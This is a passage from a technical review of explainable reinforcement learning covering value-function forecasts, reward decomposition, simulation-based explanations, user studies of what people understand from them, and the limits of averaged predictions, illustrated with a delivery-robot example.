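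De Asis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem known for making off-policy learning diverge. They used 100 horizons and a discount of 0.99. Over 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps, the weights for the longest horizon were unstable at first but consistently converged, and the final predictions were correct. The argument for stability strictly requires separate weights for each horizon. But in Lunar Lander, a network that shared its hidden layers across 64 horizons also learned steadily, without the slow-moving target network that deep Q-learning usually uses.

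### What the subtraction costs

A fixed horizon leaves out everything after it. If a feature lies between 0 and 1, the omitted part of the GVF is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ), the same limit as for the error after *H* sweeps. Dividing by γʰ also magnifies errors along with the prediction. If each fixed-horizon total is off by at most ε, the difference between two of them can be off by up to 2ε, and the EFO by up to 2ε/γʰ. The table below uses a horizon of 30 and an ε of 0.01.

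| Discount | Largest neglected tail | Largest EFO error, step 1 | Step 10 | Step 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 74 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| 1 | No limit | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

A lower discount shrinks the tail but magnifies errors late in the chart. With a discount of 0.9, a probability near the end could be off by 0.42 even if every total were accurate to 0.01, which would make that part of the chart useless.

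Ruggeri and colleagues trained their predictions with a horizon of 30 steps and a discount of 1. A sum of 30 terms is finite without discounting, so they could drop both the discount and the division it requires. Without a discount, the sum of the later terms has no general limit, but this matters only when estimating the total over the whole future. A chart of 30 EFOs is complete for its 30 steps, though an event missing from it may still happen later.

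The magnified errors are a worst case, since neighbouring totals often err in the same direction. In a table, if all the horizons start at 0 and share their step sizes, subtracting their updates gives an update for the EFO itself:

$$E_h(s,a)\leftarrow E_h(s,a)+\alpha\big[E_{h-1}(s',\pi(s'))-E_h(s,a)\big]$$

The outcome three steps from the current state is the outcome two steps from the next state. Engineers could therefore learn EFOs directly with this rule, which is off-policy and needs no subtraction or division. It gives the same answers as TPD in a table, but in a neural network the errors for different horizons may not cancel, so the direct rule may be safer.

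Either way, the agent makes *H* updates per feature after every step, while an ordinary GVF needs one. De Asis and colleagues reduce this work by adding up *n* observed steps at a time and learning only every *n*th horizon. For a horizon of 100, blocks of ten steps cut the number of operations from 100 to 19. The chart then shows only which block an event falls in. Learning from another policy's data again requires a correction for the actions inside each block.

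### A taxi with limited fuel

TPD's main test is the simulated taxi whose errors were small on average but occasionally large. For each action, the system charts the probabilities of events such as refuelling and drop-off over the next 30 steps.

The taxi's charts are easy to misread because it has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. Suppose getting stuck delays it by one step. A taxi five moves from its destination arrives on the fifth step with probability 0.59 and on the sixth with probability 0.30. From 15 moves away, its most likely arrival time is the sixteenth step, with probability 0.31. This peak is lower because the arrival time is less certain, not because the taxi is less likely to arrive. To judge whether an event will happen at all, a reader has to add up the probabilities across the steps.

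Ruggeri and colleagues compare the taxi's behaviour with 10 units of fuel and with 9. The one-unit difference changes its plan, and the charts show whether and when it refuels relative to the pick-up and drop-off. A total may not change when the plan does. For example, a taxi that refuels once has an undiscounted GVF of 1 for refuelling, whether it refuels before collecting the passenger or after dropping them off.

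Another comparison is between moving south and moving east from the same state. The taxi follows its policy after that one move, so any difference between the charts results from the move. With enough fuel, a detour of one square away and one square back would shift the whole drop-off curve two steps later without changing its total. With little fuel left, the same detour could make drop-off less likely and running out of fuel more likely. The action values would fall in both cases, but only the charts would show whether drop-off had become later or less likely.

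### Splitting the agent's own value by time

Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), the method that Towers and colleagues used to retrain Atari agents, builds the timing into the agent's own estimate. For each action, the network predicts the discounted reward at each of the next *N* steps, and one further output covers everything later. The agent adds up these outputs to get its action value. With *N* set to 3, the robot's predictions would be:

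| Action | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Everything later | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the dry road | −1 | 3.60 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 5.55 |
| Take the icy road | −1 | 2.70 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.70 |

TRD's final output covers all the rewards beyond those its other outputs predict. TRD also uses its forecasts to choose actions, as an ESP model does with its GVFs, whereas TPD charts forecasts for an agent that does not use them.

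In an example from Towers and colleagues, a drone can fly down to collect four one-point coins on successive steps, or fly up to reach a four-point treasure at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the action values are 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the treasure. Both routes collect four points, so the drone prefers the coins only because of when the points arrive. Someone who saw only the two action values could equally conclude that the treasure was worth less.

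To train the individual outputs, Towers and colleagues use essentially the direct rule above, with the discount left in. They started from existing agents and trained the new networks on a million stored steps, then on four million steps of play. In one training run with *N* at 25, the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals: 399 against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pacman. They ran about 10% fewer steps per second. For long games, each output can cover several steps, which extends the forecast without enlarging the network.

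The agents used for explanations forecast rewards over the next 40 steps. In one Space Invaders state, the forecast shows a reward about every eight or nine steps, which matches how often the agent can hit an alien. The first two peaks are sharp, at 6 and 15 steps ahead, and the later ones spread over several steps. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the difference between the forecasts for firing and waiting spikes once in each direction and then disappears. Towers and colleagues infer that an agent that waits will probably fire soon afterwards and collect the same reward slightly later.

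Heat maps can also show which parts of the image each forecast depends on. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the network's prediction for the next step depends mostly on the ball, while its prediction for 40 steps ahead depends more on the bricks. A heat map for the total value would blend the two.

TRD doesn't show where a reward comes from. On the robot's first step on the ice, the expected reward before discounting is 3, made up of 6 for deliveries, −2 for falls and −1 for the step. A road with no risk of falling but fewer deliveries could have the same forecast.

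This limitation probably contributed to a weak result in a user study. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained Ms. Pacman agents to pursue four different goals and asked 100 participants to name an agent's goal from an explanation. With a 40-step reward forecast and a description in words, participants chose correctly 34.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They also gave the forecasts the lowest ratings for ease and understanding. Most of the advantage over guessing came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. They could recognize it by its negative rewards, which no other agent had. For the other three, accuracy was close to chance, since a point for eating a dot looks the same on the chart as a point for eating a ghost. Separate forecasts of dots,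 ghosts and lives lost would remove that ambiguity, but the survey didn't test them.

### Following one likely future

A sequence of events is easier to follow than a chart of probabilities. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) simulates the policy from the present state, taking the most probable transition at every step. If the transition probabilities are unknown, a separately trained model can estimate them. Classifiers then translate the states and actions into human-chosen concepts, such as "next to the monster" or "in a trap", and a template turns these concepts into sentences.

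Users can also ask about a whole course of action, such as why the agent didn't keep going right until it reached a wall and then go up. The system adds a bonus for the suggested actions to the agent's action values. The bonus fades with distance from the present state, so the simulated agent tries the suggestion and then gradually returns to its own policy. The explanation lists the consequences that appear either in this simulation or in one of the agent's own policy, but not in both. Comparisons that use a GVF or an EFO normally change only the first action.

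For the delivery robot, a single likely trajectory can be misleading. On the icy road, the most probable result of each step is a delivery, so the simulation shows immediate success and omits the one-in-seven risk of a fall. On the gravel road, the robot stays on the road with probability 0.776 at each step, so the simulation would show it driving indefinitely, although every trip ends in a delivery. Choosing the most likely transition each time also fails to find the most likely trajectory here, because the robot is slightly less likely to still be on the gravel after six steps (0.218) than to deliver on the first (0.224). Van der Waa and colleagues mention building a Markov chain of possible futures as an alternative, which would keep the less likely outcomes.

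The researchers showed 82 people pairs of example explanations, and people tended to prefer those that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The survey measured preference, not understanding, and the researchers acknowledge that its small grid may have made explanations of single moves seem trivial.

Simulation has the practical advantage of working on an agent that is already trained. Kim and colleagues adapted it for their water tanks because TPD and TRD would both have required extra training. Their system splits the simulated rewards by component and by time step, so it shows where each reward comes from, which TRD's forecasts do not. An operator can also ask what would happen if the controller held a different action for a whole interval or behaved more cautiously. To simulate caution, the system moves each action only part of the way from the previous one towards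 the controller's original choice.

Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, replace the single trajectory with a tree. Their system, SPOT, samples several actions from the policy at the current state, merges duplicates and simulates each distinct action, then repeats this from every resulting state down to a fixed depth. The most frequent branch at each level gives the expected future, and the second most frequent first action gives the alternative. They demonstrate SPOT on traffic signals at an intersection with eight incoming lanes, where a human operator decides whether to follow the agent's advice. They leave user studies for future work.

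Building the tree requires a policy that sometimes picks different actions. For an agent that uses action values, SPOT creates one by making higher-valued actions exponentially more likely. At the junction, this policy would take the dry road 94.5% of the time, so ten sampled actions would have a 57% chance of including no icy branch to compare. Doubling every reward would cut the icy road's probability from 5.5% to 0.3%, although the robot's own behavior would not change.

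SPOT also simulates each distinct action only once per state, so its branches show the different actions the policy might choose, not the different outcomes a single action might have. On the ice, the only action is to keep driving, so a hundred samples of it would merge into one simulated step with a 10% chance of showing a fall. Simulating the action many times and keeping every outcome would fix this. If the simulated robot followed its real policy after the first move, the share of runs with a fall at each depth would then estimate the EFOs.

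## Whether people understand the agent better

A resident could be satisfied with the explanation of the robot's choice and still wrongly expect the robot to take the icy road once the city has salted it. A survey of satisfaction alone would miss this mistake. Other tests measure how well people predict the agent's next action, work out what it values, find its faults or do a task with it. The results of these measures often conflict, even within one experiment.

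Lin and colleagues did not run a user study of their ESP explanations. They wanted later studies to test whether the explanations help people identify an agent's flaws and better understand how it works. The closest evidence comes from studies of reward components.

### Describing an agent and predicting its next move

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, each bar showing the predicted future total of one reward component for one action. Alan Fern co-authored both this study and the ESP paper. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent chose which of four map quadrants to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

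One group saw only the game. A second also saw reward bars, a third also saw saliency maps (pictures that highlight the inputs that most affect the agent's estimates), and a fourth saw the game with both. Participants predicted each attack before they saw the agent's choice and the explanation for it, so their predictions depended on what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made its decisions, which the researchers scored.

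The group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions of the agent than the group that saw only the game (p = 0.005). The groups that saw just one of the two explanations did not do significantly better than the game-only group. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than people who had not (p = 0.012), and the effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). People also noticed different things depending on which explanation they saw. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximize its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

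Eight participants found a real fault in the agent: it predicted large penalties for harming its friends even when it was considering an attack on an enemy. The fault came from its learning method, SARSA, which learns the values of the exploring policy, and that policy had sometimes attacked friends at random. After training, the agent appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other option, so the fault was almost invisible in its play. All eight people had seen reward bars. About half of all participants had seen the bars, so if the bars made no difference, all eight would come from that group about once in 256 times. Most of the people who saw the bars still missed the fault.

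People's predictions of the agent's next attack showed no comparable benefit. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions and did not improve during the session. On three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. On four others, at least 75% of the people with no explanation were right. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group beat the 25% expected from guessing. Knowing which factors matter most in an agent's choices probably helps little when two targets have nearly equal values, because the choice then depends on small differences that people can't calculate in their heads.

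### Working out what an agent values

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports two experiments on whether people can identify an agent's priorities, one with a highway driving game (127 participants after exclusions) and one with Pacman (159). Some participants saw reward bars beside still images, and others saw short videos without bars. The researchers either sampled the situations from the agent's experience or picked them with HIGHLIGHTS, a program that selects moments when the choice of action matters most. Participants then compared pairs of goals, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and could answer that the agent was indifferent between them.

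Reward bars improved the answers in both games, while HIGHLIGHTS had a clear effect only in Pacman. One of the harder questions was about a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With bars and selected situations, 55% of answers were correct, compared with 44% for bars and sampled situations, 26% for selected videos and 18% for sampled videos. People were no more satisfied or confident with the bars than with the videos. The researchers acknowledge that reward bars may have suited the task too well, since the questions were about the components the bars display.

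*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) uses the same driving game to compare reward bars with videos of two futures. The car takes its preferred action in one video and its second choice in the other, then follows its own policy for several more steps in both. A GVF for the second-choice action describes the same future as the second video, but it averages over all possible runs, while the video shows only one.

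In the first experiment, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people each saw every type except the plain summary.

| Explanation | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment | Satisfaction out of 7, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary of the agent's behaviour | 0.31 | Not tested | 5.40 |
| Videos of both futures | 0.42 | 0.40 | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5.06 |
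| Videos and bars together | 0.64 | 0.63 | 5.29 |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both experiments. Differences in satisfaction were not significant, and the group with the worst answers had the highest average satisfaction. In the second experiment, 53% of participants ranked the combination last and 57% ranked the videos first, although the videos led to the fewest correct answers. Participants in that experiment always saw the combination last, so practice may have raised its score, but practice can't explain the same result in the first experiment. It is less clear how good the single explanations were. Amitai and colleagues describe them as better than random, but guessing between two goals would give a score of 0.5.

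Both papers based their bars on HRA, whose predictions for different reward components assume different policies. The bars could therefore misstate what the agent would do. Neither test would have revealed this, because participants had to name the agent's priorities and never had to predict what would happen next.

### Feeling that one understands

In a 2025 survey, Towers and colleagues asked 100 people to name a Pacman agent's goal and compared their own reward forecast with three other explanations. Each participant answered four questions per explanation, and random guessing would have been correct 25% of the time.

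| Explanation | Correct | Rated understanding out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt that they understood the sentence about as well as the video, but they did little better than guessing with the sentence. Their confidence in individual answers was also unreliable with the sentence, where "very confident" answers were right 20.8% of the time and "unconfident" ones 28.6%. Accuracy generally rose with confidence only with the video, from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "very confident" ones.

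This limits what preference surveys can establish. Van der Waa and colleagues found that people liked explanations with plenty of information about the agent's strategy, but the same people might have understood the agent better with explanations they liked less, as happened with the combined videos and bars.

### Whether a contrast is easier to use

ESP explanations compare two actions, partly because people often explain events by contrast. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether contrast makes a policy easier to understand. Participants used a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, to predict an agent's moves in a maze. The complete version always showed the action, while the contrastive version showed "same as Alice" wherever the agent acted like Alice, an imaginary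 player whose simple rule the participants had memorised. Of 87 recruits, 36 failed the practice questions, which left 51.

People answered significantly faster with the complete tree whenever the contrastive tree was large, and they rated the complete tree as easier whenever it was small. The contrastive tree was never significantly better, even when it was smaller. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have taken extra effort.

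An ESP explanation doesn't require anyone to memorise a policy, so this is only weak evidence against it. It does suggest showing both values in a comparison, not just the difference. "0.123 fewer falls" could mean 0 falls instead of 0.123, or 0.8 instead of 0.923, and a resident would probably feel very differently about the two.

### People who receive the predictions directly

*Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* reviews several experiments in which people received GVF predictions while working with a machine. In one, a prosthetic arm used its predictions to decide when to switch between functions, such as moving the elbow and moving the hand. People did not trust the arm while its predictions were hidden. When they could see the raw predictions, they understood what the arm was about to do and could time their own actions to fit.

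In one experiment, a person controlled a robotic third arm. GVFs predicted the torque in its motors, which served as a sign of impact, and a device turned the predictions into vibration on the person's own arm. The vibration helped the person position the robotic arm precisely. In a virtual foraging task, an agent used sounds to signal the value it predicted for different objects, and people foraged better with the sounds than without them.

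The review gives no participant numbers or effect sizes for these experiments, so they provide evidence that such signals can help, but don't establish how much or how often. They also measured performance more than understanding. A person can pull the arm back when the vibration grows without knowing what a discount factor is or why the prediction rose. Responding to the vibration is much easier than working out from a chart why an agent preferred one action to another.

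Modayil and colleagues studied GVFs on a table-top arm used to train new amputees. The arm has four joints, but the user has only one signal for choosing between them, so they have to cycle through the joints in a fixed order. Four GVFs learned to predict how much the user would move each joint over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. Within 15 minutes, the joint with the highest prediction was often the one the user chose next. The arm could therefore offer the joints in order from highest prediction to lowest.

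| Order of joints | Time spent switching |
|---|---|
| Observed in the session | 10.40 minutes |
| Best fixed order, projected | 9.98 minutes |
| Order set by the GVFs, projected | 8.49 minutes |

The researchers report that changing the switching order could save 14.3% of switching time, or 7.2% of the whole 20.7-minute session. They calculated this from the recording, using the user's average times for switching once, twice or three times, but nobody had tried the changing order. A person who has learned a fixed order can switch without looking, and might lose some of the saving by having to check which joint comes next. Modayil and colleagues therefore say that the user would need adequate feedback. These GVFs also describe the user's habits, so they help the machine anticipate the person but don't explain any policy of the machine's own.

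### Showing 131 predictions

A reader comparing two purchases by the larger Tug of War agent of Lin and colleagues needs 131 predictions for each purchase and 131 contributions to the preference, or 393 numbers in total. The comparison is different for every rejected purchase. The predictions also have different units, so the reader has to interpret them one by one.

People can struggle with as few as 24 bars. The agent of Anderson and colleagues had six reward components and four possible targets, with one bar for each combination. At every decision, showing participants both the bars and saliency maps added more time than the sum of what each added alone. Participants who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Some tried to use all the information and reached the wrong answer, while people with no explanation guessed correctly from a simple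 rule, such as that the agent would attack the weakest enemy.

Lin and colleagues sort the features into 11 groups and mark the MSX. They also recommend an interface that lets people explore the predictions and contributions of different actions gradually and on demand. Anderson and colleagues also favour explanations on demand, because people needed help with only some decisions. Amitai and colleagues suggest releasing information in stages and letting people control how much they see at once. None of these studies tested such an interface.

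An obvious first stage would be to show the total contribution of each group of features. Contributions are all in units of action value, so a program can add them up, which it can't sensibly do with the predictions themselves. But a total can hide a conflict. If one feature contributes +5 and another −4, the group appears as a minor reason of +1. The display could show the positive and negative totals side by side so readers know which groups to open.

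### From reward bars to GVFs

The evidence on reward bars applies most directly to the contribution charts of an ESP model, because both use a single unit and a longer bar means a larger effect on the choice. The two charts are the same when the model combines reward components in a fixed weighted sum. When the combining function is learned and nonlinear, the weights change, which adds a difficulty that none of these participants faced.

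A person who read the robot's raw GVFs like reward bars would conclude that steps were the main reason for its choice, when they matter least. The studies of priorities asked people what an agent prioritizes, but not what will happen. GVFs may work less well for the first kind of question, since two robots with different rewards can have identical GVFs, and better for the second.

GVFs should also show faults like the one that eight people found. A GVF for damage to friends would have shown the same pessimism, in units of damage that might have been easier to recognise. But most of the participants were laypeople with a few minutes per decision, whereas Lin and colleagues explained failures as experts on their own game. An engineer with a week to study an agent could find more in 131 bars than these results suggest.

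A direct test would need an agent with known faults. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a suitable design, in which 70 people were randomly assigned to see explanations or none and had to recognise why an agent had failed. For the delivery robot, engineers could corrupt the prediction of falls in one version and the weight given to falls in another, so that both versions take the icy road. They could then show one group of people only the action values, a second group the GVFs, and a third the GVFs with their contributions, and count how many in each group identify the faulty part.

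## What the predictions leave out

Even if the robot's GVFs are all exactly right and a resident understands every one of them, another robot could have the same GVFs and behave differently. How differently it could behave depends on the features the engineers chose.

### What equal GVFs guarantee

If the reward is a weighted sum of the outcome features, and the GVFs use the same discount as the reward, two policies with equal GVFs have equal value. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact to train an agent from an expert's demonstrations without knowing the expert's reward. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the vectors of discounted totals for two policies, and let *w* hold the weights of the reward. The two values are *w* · μ₁ and *w* · μ₂, so

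$$|V_1-V_2|=|w\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_2)|\leq\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The same bound holds for two actions. The robot's weights of −1, −20 and 10 have a length of 22.4, and the GVFs of its two roads are 0.43 apart, so the action values can differ by at most 9.6. The actual gap is 2.85.

The bound is more useful when nobody knows the weights. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. An agent whose totals are within 0.01 of the expert's has a value within 0.01 of the expert's, whatever the weights are. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the method as a way to avoid having to recover the true reward.

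The guarantee fails if the predictions and the reward use different discounts. Suppose one robot always delivers on its third step, and another delivers on its second or fourth step with equal probability. Without discounting, the predictions are the same for both robots, an average of three steps and one delivery. With the reward's discount of 0.9, the first robot's value is 5.39 and the second's is 5.48.

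The guarantee also weakens if the features miss part of the reward. Abbeel and Ng show that the possible loss is then proportional to the largest amount missing in any state. For example, if the reward includes a noise penalty of up to 0.5 per step, no feature covers noise, and the discount factor is 0.9, the penalties can add up to 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5. Two policies with equal GVFs could therefore differ in value by as much as 5.

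Policies with equal values can behave differently. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that several policies can have the same expected feature totals. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, the agent moved around a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region. Each region contains 256 squares, so two policies could spend the same time in every region but take different routes through it.

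### One indicator for every state and action

At the other extreme, engineers could give every state-action pair its own indicator, as in a belief map. The GVFs are then expected visits, and they reveal the policy. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, give the formula:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\text{expected discounted visits to }(s,a)}{\text{expected discounted visits to }s}$$

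The exploring robot brakes on 5% of icy steps. After it takes the icy road at the junction, its expected discounted visits are 1.186 to "drive on ice" and 0.062 to "brake on ice". Dividing 0.062 by the total of 1.248 recovers the 5%. The calculation must exclude the first action, because the person asking the question chose it.

For a state with no expected visits, the ratio is 0/0. Laroche and colleagues consider this unimportant because the agent almost surely never reaches such a state. But it could matter later if roadworks sent the robot down a street it had never been able to enter.

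The indicators must cover actions as well as states. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves that when actions don't affect what happens next, all policies visit the same states equally often. For example, a table of predicted locations could be the same for a robot that insults pedestrians and one that greets them.

The formula also assumes that the policy has no memory. Suppose one robot always waits at its depot for two steps and leaves on the third. With a discount of 0.9, its discounted visits are 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for waiting and 0.81 for leaving. A second robot leaves with probability 0.81/2.71, or about 0.30, at every step. Its expected discounted visits are the same, but it leaves immediately about 30% of the time and is still there after ten steps about 3% of the time. Laroche and colleagues prove that with a discount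 below 1, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected discounted visits.

For a realistic robot, a table of these predictions would be too long for anyone to read. With 5 million states and two actions in each, the predictions for a single action in a single state would be a list of 10 million numbers, which would take nearly four months to read at one per second. A list of the robot's action in each state would be half as long and would give the policy directly.

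### Different futures with the same average

Most useful sets of features are between these extremes, and they all share the weakness that a GVF is an average. Suppose the robot can reach a customer in one step by either a rocky path or a flight of stairs.

| | Rocky path | Stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the robot | Always 5 | 0 or 10, with equal probability |
| GVF for damage | 5 | 5 |
| Variance of the damage | 0 | 25 |
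| Chance of more than 8 units | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average over the worst 40% of trips | 5 | 10 |

If the robot breaks down at 8 units of damage, the path is safe, but the stairs destroy the robot half the time. The GVFs are the same for both routes. Splitting them by time step doesn't reveal the difference, because the expected damage at the step where it occurs is 5 on both routes.

The randomness can come from the policy instead of the stairs. Abbeel and Ng describe a policy that chooses between two other policies by coin flip at the start of each trip and follows that one throughout. Its expected totals are the average of theirs, so a robot that is careful on half its trips and reckless on the rest could have the same expected totals as one that always takes moderate risks. Abbeel and Ng's method can produce such a mixture, which would match the expert's averages even if no single trip resembled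 the expert's driving.

Averages also don't show whether two outcomes happen together. If half of all parcels arrive late and half arrive damaged, anywhere from none to half of them could arrive on time and intact.

The easiest fix is to add another feature. An indicator for "more than 8 units of damage" has a GVF of 0 for the path and 0.5 for the stairs. But someone has to know in advance that 8 is the threshold that matters, and if damage builds up over several steps, the state has to include the running total.

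### Predicting the spread

The variance of a total can be a GVF too. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, use the square of the first prediction's temporal-difference error as the feature, and the square of its discount as the discount. For an ordinary discounted total, this gives

$$V(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\delta^{2}+\gamma^{2}\,V(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

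where δ is the temporal-difference error. This works because, when the first prediction is exact, the surprises at different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances simply add up.

The falls prediction on the icy road is 0.137, so the surprise is 0.863 if the robot falls, −0.137 if it delivers and −0.014 if it stays on the road. The average squared surprise is 0.086. The robot stays on the road with probability 0.3, so the variance is 0.086/(1 − 0.81 × 0.3), or 0.113. One step earlier, at the junction, the variance is 0.092, a standard deviation of 0.30.

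Predicting the variance requires a second prediction for each feature, and errors in the first prediction carry over into the second. Sherstan and colleagues prove that the carried-over error stays in proportion to the original error. They also tested their method against an older one, which learns the average of the squared total and subtracts the square of the average. When it learned the two averages at different speeds, the older method could give a variance well below zero, which is impossible. The new method did at least as well in most tests and was less sensitive to step sizes, but the tests used only two small problems.

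A variance doesn't determine the risk either. A trip with an 80% chance of 2.5 units of damage and a 20% chance of 15 has the same average (5) and variance (25) as a trip on the stairs. But a robot that breaks at 12 units would survive every trip on the stairs and break on one in five of the other trips. To show which outcomes occur together, engineers would also need a covariance for each pair of features, and the 131 features of the larger Tug of War agent form 8,515 pairs.

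*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) keeps the whole distribution. In its illustration, an agent at a fork turns back with probability 1/6, goes right with probability 1/2 and goes left with probability 1/3. The method stores a separate table of visits for each of these futures, along with its probability, whereas an ordinary table of expected visits averages them. Engineers can then choose any feature that the state fully determines, work out its total for each future, and obtain the distribution of totals without further training. In the stairs example, the state would therefore have to record the damage.

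Wiltzer and colleagues train a group of neural networks, each of which generates sample states from one kind of future. Training was difficult, but it became much more stable when about a fifth of each target came from observed steps instead of the networks' own estimates. With a discount of 0.99, this takes about 22 steps of experience. The networks also have equal weight, so a group of ten cannot properly represent a disaster that happens on one trip in 1,000.

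In tests on a swinging pendulum and on a grid where wind pushes the agent into corners, the method predicted the distributions much better than simulations with a learned model, whose errors accumulated. On the grid, it also correctly identified one policy as better on average and another as better over the worst 40% of outcomes. Ordinary GVFs can compare the policies only on their averages.

Other researchers have scaled up models of future visits without fully separating the different possible futures. Zheng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models*, describe such models as typically hard to train. Their model generates states that an agent may visit far in the future. Because the data came from many people with different goals, it includes an extra variable for what the agent was trying to do. On 36 tasks with numerical inputs and four with images, the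 model improved the median return 1.8-fold over other ways of pre-training agents. This is good evidence that the predictions help agents learn, but Zheng and colleagues did not use them to explain anything, and the predictions describe the people who gathered the data rather than the finished agent.

A person comparing two purchases in Tug of War would also have to read 262 distributions instead of 262 numbers.

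### Outcomes nobody chose

Residents who look at predictions of steps, falls and deliveries will see nothing about noise and no warning that it is missing. Adding features helps only with outcomes that somebody has thought of.

The best reply is to predict visits to states and choose the outcomes later, as *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes for rewards. This requires a model detailed enough to distinguish loud streets from quiet ones, which brings back the problem of size. If the state doesn't include the time of day, we can't calculate how many deliveries wake people up.

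Sometimes the existing features already limit the range of a quantity they don't measure directly. If every step makes between 1.9 and 2.1 units of noise, the 2.636 discounted steps for the dry road imply a discounted total between 5.0 and 5.5, so the residents learn almost as much as they would from a noise GVF. If noise varied from 0 to 10 units per step, the total could be anywhere from 0 to 26.

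### When the world changes

GVFs describe the environment in which the agent learned them, including any opponents, as the Tug of War agent's losses to unfamiliar players showed. Even a small change in that environment can make a long-term prediction wrong. Suppose a cart always stays in its safe region, so with a discount of 0.99 its predicted discounted time there is 100 steps. If a worn wheel then gives it a 1% chance per step of leaving for good, the correct prediction falls to about 50.

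*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the environment an input to the predictions. It assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of known patterns, such as driving on ice and on salted ice, and trains a network to make predictions for many mixtures. In small grid worlds, the network's choices were right 93.6% of the time for new combinations of reward and environment. The figure was 86.7% for a baseline without the environment input and 91.3% for a version of the network trained on varied environments but not varied rewards.

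The method requires knowing the new mixture. If engineers apply the new probabilities to predictions learned under the old ones, the result is exact only for the first transition. For example, suppose salt halves the chance of a fall on each icy step to 0.05 and makes deliveries correspondingly more likely. The falls prediction on that road should drop from 0.137 to 0.068, but correcting only the first step gives 0.087. Nikulski and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting performance loss, and the bound grows with the mismatch between the environments. An unfamiliar opponent is harder to handle, because its strategy may not be a mixture of anything the agent has seen.

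When engineers don't know the new probabilities, they could report a range of predictions. Robust reinforcement learning assumes only that the probabilities belong to some plausible set. If the chance of a fall on each icy step is between 0.05 and 0.15, the falls prediction is between 0.068 and 0.205. A wide set would make the range too wide to be useful.

An agent can also help people notice when its predictions have stopped working. In *Introspective Agents*, Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016) propose GVFs about the learning process itself, including how often the agent has visited a state and how large its prediction errors tend to be. In their example, a robot predicts the colours of the walls around a 3 × 3 grid. The robot has visited one corner often, but its prediction for the upper wall there remains unreliable because that wall keeps changing colour. The robot would need both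 measures. Low visitation could warn of a new street before the robot enters it, whereas errors from a worn wheel appear only after some steps have gone wrong.

### Which inputs drove the action

A GVF shows what is likely to follow an action, but not whether the ice sensor, the clock or the battery gauge led the robot to choose that action. Beechey and colleagues address this question with a method based on Shapley values. They use a parliament whose parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats to show how the method divides credit among players. Any two parties have a majority, so each party gets a third of the credit.

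For an agent, the players are its inputs. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, give three versions of the calculation:

| What the method explains | What it measures as inputs become known |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The probability that the agent takes the action |
| Outcome | The return the agent would earn if, in this one state, it had to act on those inputs alone |
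| Prediction | The return that the agent or an observer would predict from those inputs |

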